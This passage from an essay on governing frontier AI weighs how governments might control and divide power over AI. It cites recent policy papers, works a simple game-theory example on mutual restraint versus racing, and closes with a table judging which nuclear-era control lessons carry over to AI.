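Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (2026), expects governments to take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real and no state will tolerate them indefinitely. He thinks this control could last because a government that controls chips and advanced AI could use the AI to watch competing developers and keep its lead, whereas a printing press could not be used to stop others from printing. If he is right, the state could regain some of the exclusivity that physical possession once gave the Commission, but the same methods would also give it far more power over everyone else.

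He therefore wants to divide that power between the intelligence services and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations. Only the last two divisions can restrain a president, because they include bodies outside the executive. An intelligence service and a civilian department may check each other's mistakes, as the Commission and the armed forces sometimes did, but both have to obey the president.

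*We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes the premise. It focuses more on how much power the executive already has than on how to share it. It points out that the administration can penalise an AI company without a specific statute or published reasons. Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". The paper warns that a future administration could use the same powers against a company whose model it considered too "woke" or guilty of spreading misinformation.

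Private suppliers are currently among the few parties that can refuse the executive. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a struggle over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for machines in war. Companies are poorly suited to set those limits permanently, since nobody elected them and their interests change. Courts and Congress have a better claim, but current arrangements seldom give them the information and time they need.

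Written limits would help if outsiders could check them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit the development and release of frontier AI in ways that auditors can verify and report. Such a limit could bind a government laboratory as well as a private one. Martin and Kelly's companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, which answers the common objection that a country with limits would lose the race.

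Whether restraint is rational depends on what winning alone would be worth. Suppose, with invented values, that each government scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. If it expects the other to hold back with probability p, then:

value of holding back = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is better for each side when it puts the chance that the other will also hold back above two thirds. Inspections help because they give each side grounds to raise that estimate. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better however likely the other side was to hold back, and an agreement could last only if each side could detect a breach and respond before the other gained much from it.

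The nuclear precedent suggests that governments will accept easy inspections and avoid harder ones. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. It describes monitoring large data centres as the most straightforward starting point for AI. Monitoring only those centres would miss smaller training runs and existing models, and a government that signed such an agreement could still use its permitted models against its own citizens.

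### The six verdicts

The judgements below apply to closed models unless marked otherwise in the table, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who has a copy.

| Lesson | What made it work for atomic weapons | What breaks it for AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the body that holds apart from the body that uses | A capsule was in one place, and its custodian had no bombers | Other copies exist, and whoever holds the weights on suitable machines can run them | Fails |
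| Let no one act alone | Arming or launching took two people in known places | Customers act alone, and one manager may command both signatories | Survives in altered form, for access to weights, changes and releases |
| Control authorisation when possession cannot be kept | The lock was inside a weapon that its holder could not easily rebuild | Local copies, resold access and rival models | Survives in altered form, for services on the owner's servers |
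| Give the custodian its own experts and access | The Commission owned the leading laboratory | Companies employ most of the experts and can set the terms of entry | Survives, but needs a legal right of entry |
| Keep records and report to the legislature | Weapons were few and countable | Nobody can count copies or measure a model's intentions | Survives in altered form, as reports on chips, incidents and audits |
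| Do not mistake civilian control for divided power | Presidents commanded both sides, but needed many people to carry out their orders | AI may replace the people who could refuse | Survives, and applies to open-weight models too |
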